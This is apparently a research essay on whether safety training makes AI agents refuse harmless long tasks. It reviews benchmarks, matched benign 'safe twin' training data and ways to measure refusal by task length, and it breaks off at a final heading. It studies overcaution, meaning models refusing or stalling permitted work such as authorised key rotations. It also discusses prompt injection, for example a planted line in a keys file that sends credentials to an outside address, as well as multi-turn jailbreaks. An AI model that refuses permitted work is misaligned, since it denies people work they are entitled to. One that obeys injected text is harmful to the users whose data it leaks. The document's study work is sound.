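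Huang and colleagues also made a short version of the set, with the same questions and responses but without the long contexts. They mixed each version in equal parts with LongAlign, a collection of ordinary long tasks, and trained two models on the mixtures. The table shows the share of safe responses on their own benchmark, with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Safety examples used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
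|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Short version, with LongAlign | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Long version, with LongAlign | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The researchers conclude that short safety examples and ordinary long tasks are no substitute for long safety examples. This is correct but incomplete, because the short safety examples produced more than 60% of the gain in both models. The remaining 4 or 5 points are only about twice their standard error on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, if the scores are treated as independent. Removing the contexts also removed material that the questions were about, so the short and long examples differed in more than length.

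This control comes close to the experiment needed to test the length-cue hypothesis. In the short mixture, the safety examples were short and the long examples were ordinary tasks, so a long context was a cue to help. In the long mixture, both kinds of example could be long. A model that relied mainly on length should have become less safe in long contexts after training on the short mixture, but both models became safer, so they evidently learned something from the content. The long mixture improved safety further, which would be expected if the models used length as a cue, but also if the long mixture simply gave more practice at finding hazards in long documents.

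Huang and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless long tasks, which would distinguish these explanations. Their safety benchmark is multiple-choice, and in several of its tasks the safe option is to reject the question, so a model could do well on those by always choosing to refuse. They tested ordinary long work with LongBench, a set of reading tasks. Llama scored 44.8 after training on the long mixture and 46.8 after the short one, while Qwen scored 46.8 and 39.3. Both models scored higher than before training with either mixture.

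These scores are good evidence against a blanket rule of refusing whenever the context is long, because a model that had learned that rule could not have improved on LongBench. They are much weaker evidence against a narrower rule of refusing when a long context also involves a sensitive subject, since few general reading tasks involve access keys or security work.

An example in the paper's appendix shows why that matters. A user who claims to be a cybersecurity analyst asks about common hacking techniques, with a long document on cybercrime as context. Before training, both models chose an answer that named some well-known techniques. Afterwards, both chose a refusal that offered help with legal security testing instead. Huang and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the user does ask how people gain unauthorised access. But a real analyst might reasonably see the refusal as over-refusal.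 The paper doesn't show how the trained models answered the same question without the document, so readers can't tell whether context length contributed to the refusals.

The set also provides some evidence that safe behaviour can extend well beyond the context lengths used in training, though it does not always do so. After training on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, this time without LongAlign, Qwen2.5 7B gained about 15 points on the safety benchmark at each of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.4 points at 32,000, 3.4 at 64,000 and 1.4 at 128,000. A learned tendency to refuse requests in long contexts might also extend further beyond the training lengths in some models than in others.

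### The experiment nobody seems to have published

There seems to be no published experiment that varies how strongly length predicts refusal in the training data and then measures refusals of harmless long tasks. Researchers could run one with existing methods by training several copies of one model on the same hazardous examples and the same number of benign ones, changing only how many of the benign examples are long. If copies trained on fewer long benign examples refused more harmless long tasks but about the same number of harmless short ones, training would be the cause. If refusals of harmless long tasks stayed level across the copies, the concern would be much weaker, at least for similar models and tasks.

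The system cards that developers published in 2026 also don't appear to break down refusal rates on benign requests by the length of an agent's task. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better across longer trajectories, but a model could achieve that either by reading long tasks more carefully or by refusing more of them. To tell which, readers would need the model's refusal rate on legitimate long tasks.

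## Matched benign long trajectories in training

Even without that experiment, a developer can weaken the link between length and refusal by adding harmless long tasks to the training data. How much this helps depends on which tasks the developer adds. A matched benign trajectory is a harmless trajectory made to resemble a hazardous one in length, turns, tools and style, so a model has to use the content to tell them apart. Asif and colleagues call these safe twins.

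Matching works when surface features are equally common among hazardous and benign examples. If S stands for all the surface features of a trajectory taken together, the condition is:

P(S | hazardous) = P(S | benign)

When this holds, knowing S does not change the odds of a hazard, so a model gains nothing by learning to rely on it.

### What to match

Four of the features in S grow together in agent work: the number of tokens, the number of steps, the share of text that comes from tools, and the position of the decisive text. The decisive text is the passage that determines whether the next action is right, such as the attacker's line in the keys file or the routine instruction to rotate the keys. The other three features in S are the topic, alarming vocabulary (such as "credentials" or "delete"), and the source that generated the text.

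The developer has to match these features in combination. Suppose 900 of the 3,600 long hazardous episodes in the invented training set involve access keys and none of the 400 long benign ones do. The developer adds 3,200 long benign tasks, of which 20 involve keys. Half of all long episodes are now hazardous, but 98% of the long episodes that involve keys (900 of 920) are hazardous. The model could still learn to refuse whenever a task is long and involves keys. Balancing one feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Liu and colleagues balanced sensitive words, the effect of formatting doubled.

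If a language model writes all the attacks while the benign tasks come from real engineers' logs, the trained model can learn to tell them apart by writing style. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents, avoids this mismatch by having a language model write both the safe and the unsafe trajectories, with varied lengths. The same concern applies to the responses. Dai and colleagues have the model they are protecting write its own safe actions, which keeps the training examples close to its usual style.

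Preference training still requires matching. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* compares two trajectories for the same task, so the task can't explain why one is better. But if the better trajectory in long tasks is nearly always the one that stopped, the model can still learn to stop in long tasks. The developer also needs long tasks in which the better trajectory is the one that finished.

### Three ways to build a harmless counterpart

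For the hazardous billing migration, the developer could add an unrelated long task, such as 150 steps of reorganising a museum's catalogue. The developer could instead keep the migration and either delete the attacker's line from the keys file, so that the agent carries on, or replace it with the authorised instruction to rotate the keys.

| Feature | Unrelated task | Hazard removed | Action authorised |
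|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, steps and tool share | Matched if chosen carefully | Matched | Matched |
| Position of decisive text | Nothing to decide | Nothing to decide | Matched |
| Topic | Different | Matched | Matched |
| Alarming vocabulary | Usually absent | Partly lost with the hazard | Matched if checked |
| Source of text | Often different | Matched | Matched except for the new passage |

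Unrelated benign tasks are the easiest to obtain because developers can take them from existing collections. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety training method for agents, adds 50,000 harmless tool-using trajectories from three public collections to its 28,705 safety trajectories, to keep the model from becoming too cautious. Such trajectories, if long enough, should discourage the model from refusing all long tasks, but they do little to stop it from learning narrower rules. The method makes its safety trajectories by writing a harmless trajectory and then inserting a risk. Developers could also train on the harmless originals, which would match the risky versions much more closely than anything from a public collection and take almost no extra work to produce.

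Removing the hazard produces a benign example that matches the harmful one in both topic and length. But the agent never has to do anything sensitive at step 150, so the example doesn't teach it that a sensitive action can be right late in a task. The model could learn to refuse long tasks that mention sending or replacing keys, and those refusals would be correct every time in training.

Authorising the action closes that gap, since the agent has to rotate the keys at step 150 to get the example right. But if authorisation appears only in benign examples, the model may learn to trust any claim of authorisation, so the training set also needs hazardous versions with forged or expired permission.

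*AgentBoundary* shows how to build such a set, though it uses the set to test agents. Each family contains four versions of one task with the same tools and general workflow. A language model starts with an openly harmful task and disguises its purpose so that it looks routine but is still forbidden. The model then writes a plainly lawful task with the same topic and tools, and combines the disguise with the lawful setup to make a task that looks risky but is permitted. Because appearance and permission vary separately, an agent that judges by appearance will fail on two of the four versions.

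Current models do poorly on permitted tasks that look risky. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Some of those failures may come from lack of skill, but the results suggest that models would learn most from examples with an authorised action.

### A procedure for matching

1. In each long hazardous trajectory, mark the decisive text and write one sentence stating what makes the next action wrong. In the billing task, the keys would go to an outside address without the company's permission.
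2. Copy the trajectory up to that text and change only that fact. Make one version without the hazard and one with the action authorised. Have the same model rewrite the hazardous passage at the same length, so that a rewritten passage is not itself a sign of a benign task.
3. Let the agent continue from the change in each version, because later tool outputs may depend on it. Keep the runs in which it responds correctly, and correct the others.
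4. Check that the rules forbid the hazardous action and permit the benign one. A second model can check every version, and people can check a sample.
5. Add unrelated long benign tasks for variety and short hazardous ones for balance, until hazards are equally common in every band of length, steps and tool share.
6. Set some of the data aside for testing, keeping all versions of a trajectory on the same side of the split.
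7. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the surface features alone, then test it on the data set aside. If it does better than chance, find the feature responsible, repair the set and repeat the check.

*HazardArena* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. For an unsafe instruction, it generates a refusal example in which the robot carries out the harmless first part of the task, approaches the work area, and then returns to a safe resting position without doing anything dangerous. The example therefore includes the harmless beginning, and the refusal comes where the danger arises.

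Developers often delete near-duplicates from generated data, as *RePolicy* does. This can undo the matching, because two trajectories that differ in one line are near-duplicates by design. The filter should compare whole families with one another, not the versions within a family.

The classifier in the last step needs to handle combinations of features. A model that only adds up separate effects could miss a rule such as "long and about keys", whereas a small decision tree can find it. Passing the check is still limited evidence, because a language model can use features that nobody thought to list. A stronger version of the check hides the decisive text and gives a text classifier everything else before the agent's response. If the classifier can still predict the label, the hazardous and benign trajectories differ in some way unrelated to the hazard.

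### Repairing the 10,000 episodes

In the invented training set, 3,600 of the 4,000 long episodes are hazardous, as are 1,200 of the 6,000 short ones. Adding 3,200 benign long episodes reduces the hazardous share of long episodes to half. Refusing every long task and carrying out every short one is then correct in 8,400 of 13,200 episodes, or 64%. Carrying out every task is correct just as often, so refusing based on length no longer improves accuracy.

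Length still helps predict hazards, because half of the long episodes are hazardous but only 20% of the short ones are. The odds of a hazard are therefore four times higher in long episodes, down from the original 36 times. A model could still combine this difference with other weak evidence and refuse more readily in long tasks.

An accuracy check would miss this. A better measure is how often a randomly chosen hazardous episode is longer than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half and 50% as the chance level.

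| Episodes added | Total | Hazardous share of long episodes | Hazardous share of short episodes | Ranking by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 90% | 20% | 84% |
| 3,200 benign long | 13,200 | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| 14,000 benign long | 24,000 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 3,200 benign long and 3,600 hazardous short | 16,800 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Either of the last two repairs completely removes the link between length and hazard. The first adds 14,000 benign long episodes, bringing their total to 14,400, four times the number of hazardous long ones. The second adds 3,200 benign long episodes and 3,600 hazardous short ones, so that half of the long episodes and half of the short ones are hazardous. If a long episode has 100,000 tokens and a short one has 2,000, the first repair adds 1.4 billion tokens and the second adds about 327 million.

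The developer could balance the numbers without new data by deleting 3,500 of the hazardous long episodes, but that would remove most of the examples the training was meant to provide. Repeating each of the 400 benign long episodes 36 times would also balance the numbers, but the model could memorise those 400 tasks instead of learning that long tasks are usually fine.

These figures group all long trajectories together. If the hazardous trajectories in that group average 150,000 tokens and the benign ones 60,000, length still predicts refusal within the group. Pairing each hazardous trajectory with a benign one of nearly the same length avoids this problem.

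### A defence trained on matched conversations

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, applied matching to chat models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to respond in three parts: an assessment of what the user wants, a decision to comply or refuse, and the reply itself. The harmful conversations came from five multi-turn attack methods aimed at requests from AdvBench, and the benign ones came from UltraChat, a collection of multi-turn dialogues. The researchers mixed the two groups in equal parts and matched them in surface form and depth so that neither feature would correlate with harmfulness.

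The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning and computed the reward automatically. They knew which group each conversation belonged to, so a simple rule could compare the model's final decision with the correct one. The model earned the reward if the two matched and it had written a reply. Only the last turn counted, because that is where these attacks make their harmful request.

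The table shows the results. The "prompt only" models received the instruction to assess and decide but no training. Safety is the average share of safe responses on five collections of multi-turn attacks. The last two columns give refusal rates on XSTest and XSB, two tests of over-refusal.

| Model | Safety | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
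| Llama, prompt only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, prompt only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Training made both models much safer, but over-refusal also rose well beyond the margin of error. In Llama, the prompt had little effect on over-refusal, so training accounts for nearly all of the rise. In Qwen, the prompt alone produced more than half of the rise on XSB.

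Over-refusal after training on the matched data varies with the training method. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama on the same conversations with six other methods, its refusal rate on XSTest ranged from 8.4% to 16.8%. The methods that kept over-refusal lowest also improved safety least. The method with 8.4% refusal reached 67.2% safety, compared with 86.3% for the method with 16.8% refusal.

Changing the mixture of harmful and benign conversations did not solve the problem either. Adding a larger share of harmful conversations made the model more resistant to attacks written by people but greatly increased over-refusal, while a larger share of benign ones reduced over-refusal only slightly.

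These results cannot show what matching achieved, because Ma and colleagues did not train a model on unmatched conversations for comparison. Without matching, over-refusal might have risen by the same amount or even more. Replacing the benign conversations with shorter ones while keeping everything else the same would provide that comparison. The researchers would also need refusal rates on harmless conversations of different lengths.

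The matching was also incomplete. The model wrote the assistant's replies in both groups, but the users' messages came from UltraChat in one and from attack methods in the other, so the model could have learned to recognise the style or subject of an attack. No training conversation exceeded seven turns or about 14,000 tokens, so the study can't show whether matching works for an agent at 120,000 tokens.

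### Why refusals can rise even when the cue is gone

Matching makes a surface feature useless for predicting the label. It doesn't determine how cautious the model should be when the content is ambiguous, so refusals can still rise by the same amount at every length.

The share of hazardous examples in training affects this general caution. If half the examples are hazardous and every correct decision earns the same reward, the best policy is to refuse whenever the content is more typical of hazardous examples than of benign ones. If only 1 task in 1,000 is hazardous in real use, that policy makes sense only if a missed hazard is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 20% of the training examples are hazardous, the best policy is to refuse when the content is at least four times as typical of hazardous examples as of benign ones. That policy makes sense in the same real use if a missed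 hazard is about 250 times as bad as a needless refusal.

Both complete repairs of the 10,000 episodes remove length as a cue, but the one that takes less work leaves 50% of the set hazardous, while the other leaves 20%. A developer who chooses the easier repair may therefore get a model that refuses more often at all lengths. A larger penalty for needless refusals, or more weight on benign examples at every length, could correct this without bringing the length cue back.

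Extra benign conversations barely reduced over-refusal in the study by Ma and colleagues, although this reasoning suggests they should have reduced it substantially. This is probably because ordinary UltraChat conversations look nothing like harmful requests, so adding more of them teaches the model little about requests that merely look harmful, which are the ones XSTest contains. Xue and colleagues likewise got far more benefit from 248 closely matched requests than from about 22,000 general ones. For long tasks, a few thousand examples of permitted key rotations and deletions may therefore help more than a much larger number of uneventful coding sessions.

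### Measures that work alongside matching

Matched examples are more useful if the training rewards the agent for finishing them. The reward used by Ma and colleagues depends on the model's decision, which works for chat, but an agent could decide to comply and then stall. In the benign billing task, the reward should depend on whether the new keys are in the vault and the migration works. *Beyond Task Completion* describes FATE, a method that turns a model's own failures into corrected examples and selects among them by security, usefulness, over-refusal and whether the trajectory is valid. If those failures included late refusals, FATE would produce corrections for the tasks where the model stops.

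Developers can also concentrate training on the turns where the model is least consistent. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* does this with a method called TAD-Align. For each turn, the model produces eight responses, and another model scores them for safety and helpfulness. The method then calculates how uncertain the turn is:

uncertainty = variance of the safety scores × e^(−average safety score)

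A turn has high uncertainty if some of its responses are safe and others aren't, especially if their average safety score is low. The method applies a softmax to the uncertainties to get a weight for each turn. The reward is the weighted sum of the safety scores plus a tenth of the helpfulness scores.

In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, TAD-Align lowered refusals of harmless requests from 8.5% to 7.5% on OR-Bench and from 17.0% to 12.8% on PHTest, a similar benchmark. An earlier safety method, SPA-VL, raised them to 17.5% and 27.0%. Safety training therefore doesn't have to increase over-refusal. But TAD-Align also included a stage of refusal training with harmless health and financial advice, so its turn weights may not have caused the drop.

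The weights may also have little effect in long tasks. If safety scores run from 0 to 1, the formula can give the most uncertain turn only about 17% more weight than a perfectly consistent one. In a 150-step trajectory with one uncertain step, that step would get less than 1% of the total weight. Putting the whole reward on the last turn avoids this dilution. When Ma and colleagues spread their reward across all turns, over-refusal fell to its lowest level, but the model became less safe. For long agent tasks, a developer could give most of the weight to the step marked as decisive and the rest to completing the task.

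### Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse

Another way to find useful benign examples is to look for harmless requests that existing models refuse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *FalseReject*, a set of about 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful. One model writes a request, a second judges whether it is unsafe, and a pool of other models tries to answer it. The request stays in the set only if at least one of them refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. The training responses answer the safe reading of the request in detail and explain the risk in the unsafe one.

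The researchers trained base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from this set. For Llama 3 8B, adding the 1,300 examples raised the share of useful responses from 57% to 99% on the set's own test and from 45% to 65% on difficult OR-Bench requests. The OR-Bench gain is better evidence because the researchers wrote the set's training requests and its test using the same process. Safety on four collections of harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly.

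A developer could apply the same filter to long work by giving several agents permitted long tasks and keeping the tasks that at least one agent refuses late in the run. However, Zhang and colleagues count a partial answer as useful if it avoids the unsafe part. An agent that rotated the test keys but left the live ones alone might pass by that standard, even though nothing in the company's rules called for that caution.

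### Refusals without a stock sentence

The wording of the refusals matters as well as the choice of tasks. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety response opened with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gave reasons. Another version kept only the reasons. Removing the stock refusal raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest from 39% to 71%. Compliance was 80% when the reasons named the requested action.

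Safety declined slightly. With reasons only, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second collection.

In one experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to responses whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance with harmless "money" requests also fell, from 60% to 42%, so the effect extended beyond the chosen word. Still, for each of the five words, compliance was lowest in the version that attached the sentence to that word. If the same sentence appeared mainly in long examples, it might become attached to length in a similar way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

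In the hazardous billing task, the response could replace a stock refusal with an explanation that the line in the file would send the company's keys to an outside address, which the engineer didn't ask for. This explanation ties the refusal to the line and the destination, which differ between the hazardous and benign versions.

### Cost, leftover traces and lost vigilance

Long examples take a lot of resources to produce and train on. TAD-Align had 11,270 dialogues, averaging four turns, but used only 7,000 in reinforcement learning because of limited computing resources. Branching reduces the number of steps needed to produce matched trajectories. Running 3,200 new tasks of 150 steps takes 480,000 steps, whereas continuing 3,200 existing trajectories for ten steps after the change takes 32,000. The model must still process each long context during training.

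Checking the labels also takes work. In *AgentBoundary*, people reviewed 2,787 families and found the intended contrast between permitted and forbidden versions in 98.0%. At that rate, 72 of 3,600 billing-style pairs would lack it. Some of these could teach the model to refuse permitted work or carry out forbidden actions.

Even a well-matched set can contain traces of how the developer made it. If the attacker's lines all begin with "Important", or the model that writes permissions always mentions a ticket number, the trained model can rely on that. Even a trace that doesn't sound like a refusal can cause trouble. When Kim and Kim began every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" and followed it with reasons, the model complied with only 44% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 71% without the phrase. Using several models to write both kinds of passage, and varying the responses,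 makes any one habit less reliable as a cue. Varying the stock refusal in 15 ways raised compliance in Kim and Kim's model, but only to 55%.

The most serious objection is that teaching a model to continue with sensitive work may make it less vigilant. *AgentBoundary* includes a version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B labelled "uncensored". It completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary version. But it acted safely on only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary version. A developer who measured only completed work would miss this drop in safety.

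Systems can complete more permitted tasks and also become safer. In *AgentBoundary*, correcting unsafe or needlessly cautious reasoning raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by 18.2 percentage points and safety on forbidden tasks by 5.4 points, averaged over ten systems.

Including reasoning about safety in benign examples may help too. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on general reasoning examples, it responded safely to 17% of AdvBench's harmful requests. The base model had no safety training to lose, so this shows only that helpful examples don't create vigilance by themselves. Adding the 1,300 harmless requests, with reasoning that separated safe readings from unsafe ones, raised the figure to 100%. A benign billing example might likewise protect vigilance better if the agent checks where the new keys will go and who approved the change before rotating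 them. The developer should pair this example with a hazardous version in which the same check reveals a forged approval.

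## Measuring over-refusal by length

A developer who adds matched benign trajectories to the training data still has to check whether they worked. The standard over-refusal tests can't show this because they use short prompts.

### What short prompts can show

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process. They added 200 unsafe questions as contrasts, such as how to kill a person. Every question is a single English sentence. Three of the researchers graded the answers by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models they tested were too sensitive to particular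 words.

These questions soon became easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of them. To build a harder test, they had one language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones and three others vote on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models rejected. They also added 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the hard safe ones.

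Some refusals on OR-Bench are probably correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic, which would be roughly 1,400 of the 80,000. The hard subset selects prompts that models reject, so toxic prompts would tend to collect there unless a later check removed them. These mislabelled prompts matter less for a comparison across lengths than for measuring a model's exact over-refusal rate, because the same prompts are mislabelled at every length.

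*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces XSB, which extends XSTest's approach to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marks the words likely to trigger a refusal.

All three tests measure how a model reacts to alarming words with almost nothing else in its context. A model that handled short requests perfectly but refused anything sensitive beyond 50,000 tokens would get excellent scores on all of them. A developer could test whether length makes alarming words more likely to trigger a refusal by putting the same questions at the end of long, harmless conversations. This test would still leave out tools, permissions and half-finished work, which matter most in agent tasks.

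### Refusals by turn in the extended XSB

The multi-turn version of XSB does report results by turn. It has 30 scenarios, each with 20 prompts that are safe within the scenario but often unsafe outside it. In one, a user learning German wants sentences translated, including a question about buying weapons on the dark web. Yuan and colleagues give running averages over the first 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, which implies about 51% on turns 6 to 20. Qwen2-VL's rate of full compliance fell from just under 40% to 27%.

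The context stops growing after the fifth turn because the model receives only the current prompt and up to four of its own previous responses, so this apparent effect of length probably has another cause. The model sees the scenario only on the first turn. By turn 20, it may get another alarming question with only its last four answers to suggest that the user wants a translation, so a refusal could be reasonable. Yuan and colleagues think the model's answers drift away from the scenario and then mislead it when they become its context.

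Keeping the whole conversation in the context would turn this into a test of length. The researchers would also have to shuffle the prompts within each scenario, in case the later ones are harder.

### BLINDSPOT and its safe twins

BLINDSPOT, the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, is closer to real agent work. It places an agent in a simulated workplace where files, approvals and permissions change as the agent acts, and a second language model plays the user. It covers 35 scenarios in seven domains, including finance and software operations, and 22 families of attack. The researchers collected more than 2,500 trajectories with an average of 14.7 turns and gave each one of five outcomes:

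- Safe completion: the agent finishes a permitted task without doing anything forbidden.
- Correct refusal: it declines or blocks a forbidden action.
- Unsafe completion: it carries out or enables a forbidden action.
- Over-refusal: it refuses a permitted task or restricts it without support from the rules.
- Indeterminate: a fault in a tool or the environment prevents any conclusion.

The last category keeps technical faults out of the refusal count. For example, if the company's vault were offline during the billing migration, the agent's failure to rotate the keys would count as indeterminate.

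Each safe twin changes only the fact that makes the action wrong. In one pair, a finance analyst asks the agent to find and summarise a confidential report, then to send it outside the company without approval. In the safe twin, the analyst asks the agent to send it to a colleague who has permission to see it. The table shows results for six of the thirteen models.

| Model | Unsafe completions under attack | Safe twins completed | Over-refusal on safe twins |
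|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 98% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 85% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% | 32% |

Mistral Large 3 did worst on both counts, so a high over-refusal rate may come from poor judgement about what the rules allow, not only from strong safety training.

However, some of these figures can't be right. A twin can't be both completed and over-refused, yet Llama 3.3 70B's completion and over-refusal rates on the twins add up to 107%, too much for rounding to explain. For all thirteen models, over-refusal is also exactly one percentage point lower on the twins than on benign tasks overall, a pattern that separate measurements would rarely produce. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the over-refusal rates need checking against the underlying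 trajectories before anyone relies on small differences between models.

The researchers also don't report how over-refusal changes with the number of turns, in either the main text or the appendices. They do report this for unsafe completions, which for GPT-4o rise from 5% when the interaction stops after one turn to 22% over the full length. They could probably produce the same breakdown for over-refusal without new experiments, because BLINDSPOT records every message and tool call. It would cover fairly short tasks, though, since 14.7 turns is about a tenth of the length of the billing migration.

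### Separating caution from lack of skill

*AgentBoundary* controls the comparison more tightly by using four versions of each task that vary apparent risk and permission independently. The main test covers 17 systems and has 1,000 of these four-task families. For 16 of the systems, the most common failure within a family was to handle the forbidden task safely but not complete the permitted task that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, acted safely on 99.9% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 40.4% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. For Kimi K3, the figures were 99.5% and 58.7%.

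The software around a model also affects the result. GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the permitted tasks that look risky on its own and 28.1% in Codex, a coding agent. In OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using tools until the task is done, it completed 36.6%. Comparisons of a model before and after safety training therefore need to use the same software.

These scores count completed tasks rather than refusals, so an agent can score low without being too cautious. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, completed 4.6% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, but it handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly, so it probably lacked the skill to do them. The plainly harmless version of each task helps to separate lack of skill from excess caution, because an agent that completes that version but not the risky-looking one can do this kind of work.

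The same idea works for length, which none of the four versions varies. A long and a short copy of each would make eight versions per family. If length reduced completion of the risky-looking permitted task much more than completion of the plainly harmless one, loss of skill would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### One task at several lengths

A test for a length cue can start with benign tasks that end in a clearly permitted action, such as the key rotation. The developer pads copies of each task to, say, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The added text should be the kind of code, logs and documents the agent normally reads, since random tokens made the padding experiments hard to interpret. All copies should have the same number of steps, because even if the chance of refusing at each step is constant, a task with more steps is more likely to end in a refusal.

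If refusals rise with length, the developer can vary the four features that usually grow together. Testing two levels of each is enough to find out which ones affect refusals.

| Feature | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 16,000 | 128,000 |
| Steps | 15 | 150 |
| Share of text from tools | 25% | 75% |
| Position of the decisive text | Start | End |

Combining these levels gives 16 versions. With 75 tasks in each, the developer needs 1,200 runs and can estimate the effect of each feature by comparing the 600 runs at one level with the 600 at the other. Testing the features one at a time with the same precision would take 3,000 runs, with 600 for a baseline and 600 for each change. Some combinations are awkward to build. For example, a 150-step task fits into 16,000 tokens only if each step averages about 107 tokens, so the tool outputs would have to be very short.

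Half of the tasks should end in a sensitive action and half in an ordinary one. The model may have learned to refuse long tasks only when they end in a sensitive action, and an average over all tasks could hide this.

The developer runs the whole set on the model before and after safety training, with the same prompt, tools and surrounding software, and with any separate filters turned off. For each run, it helps to record whether the agent completed the task, refused or restricted it, failed for lack of skill, or hit a technical fault. Needless requests for approval count as refusals.

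### The excess in figures

Suppose the results for short and long tasks are as follows.

| Benign tasks refused | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Long | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

The length-specific excess is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. A developer who tested only the trained model would find its refusal rate 11 points higher on long tasks than on short ones, but 3 of those points were there before training. Comparing only long tasks before and after training would show a 10-point rise, including 2 points from added caution at every length.

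The effect also appears in the ratios, since training doubled refusals on short tasks and tripled them on long ones. When the two measures disagree, the developer should report both.

### How many tasks the test needs

Refusals of benign tasks are often rare, so a small test can easily miss a real difference. For two groups with refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks needed in each group is about:

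n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell a 2% refusal rate from a 5% rate, the developer needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 585 tasks per group. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The excess depends on four measured rates, so it is less certain than a difference between two. With 585 tasks in each of the four groups, an estimated excess of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12. With 100 tasks in each, the interval runs from about −1.5 to 17.5, so the developer couldn't tell whether there was any excess. Detecting a smaller excess takes more tasks. If training raised refusals of long tasks only to 10%, the excess would be 3 points, and the test would need about 1,700 tasks per group.

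These numbers assume independent runs. Using the same tasks before and after training usually reduces noise, because each task is compared with itself. Repeating a few tasks many times is much less useful. Sixty tasks run ten times each make 600 runs, but if refusals depend mainly on the task, they provide little more information than running each task once.

A result of zero should also be read with caution, because finding no refusals in 300 benign tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of 1%. A model with that rate has about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For the company that handles 200,000 long tasks, nearly all of them benign, a 1% rate would mean almost 2,000 needless refusals.

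### Estimating the refusal rate per step

The per-step refusal rate shows whether an agent becomes more likely to refuse as it works. To estimate it, the developer divides the tasks into bands of steps, then divides the number of refusals in each band by the number of steps the agents took there. A task that finishes or breaks down adds only the steps taken up to that point.

Suppose an agent attempts 600 benign tasks of different lengths.

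| Steps | Tasks entering the band | Steps taken | Refusals | Refusals per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 600 | 24,000 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 51–100 | 400 | 16,000 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 101–150 | 200 | 8,000 | 12 | 1.5 |

The number of refusals doubles from the first band to the last, but the rate per step rises sixfold because far fewer tasks are still running. These rates are rough because the counts are small. For example, six refusals are consistent with an underlying average from about 2 to 13.

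A rising rate could still mean that late steps involve more sensitive actions. To rule this out, the developer can put the same action at different points. The agent might reach the permitted key rotation at step 10 in one version, step 50 in another and step 150 in a third, with the tasks otherwise as similar as possible. The developer then measures the share of agents that refuse that action at each position.

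Replaying recorded trajectories takes less compute than running every task in full. The developer saves the first 149 steps of a task, gives the record to the model and asks only for the next action. Every replay tests the model at step 150, so the sample keeps the tasks it would tend to refuse earlier in a complete run. Using the same records before and after training also keeps the contexts identical. However, the trained model may have acted differently over those 149 steps, so the developer should compare some replays with complete runs.

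### When the grader makes more mistakes on long tasks

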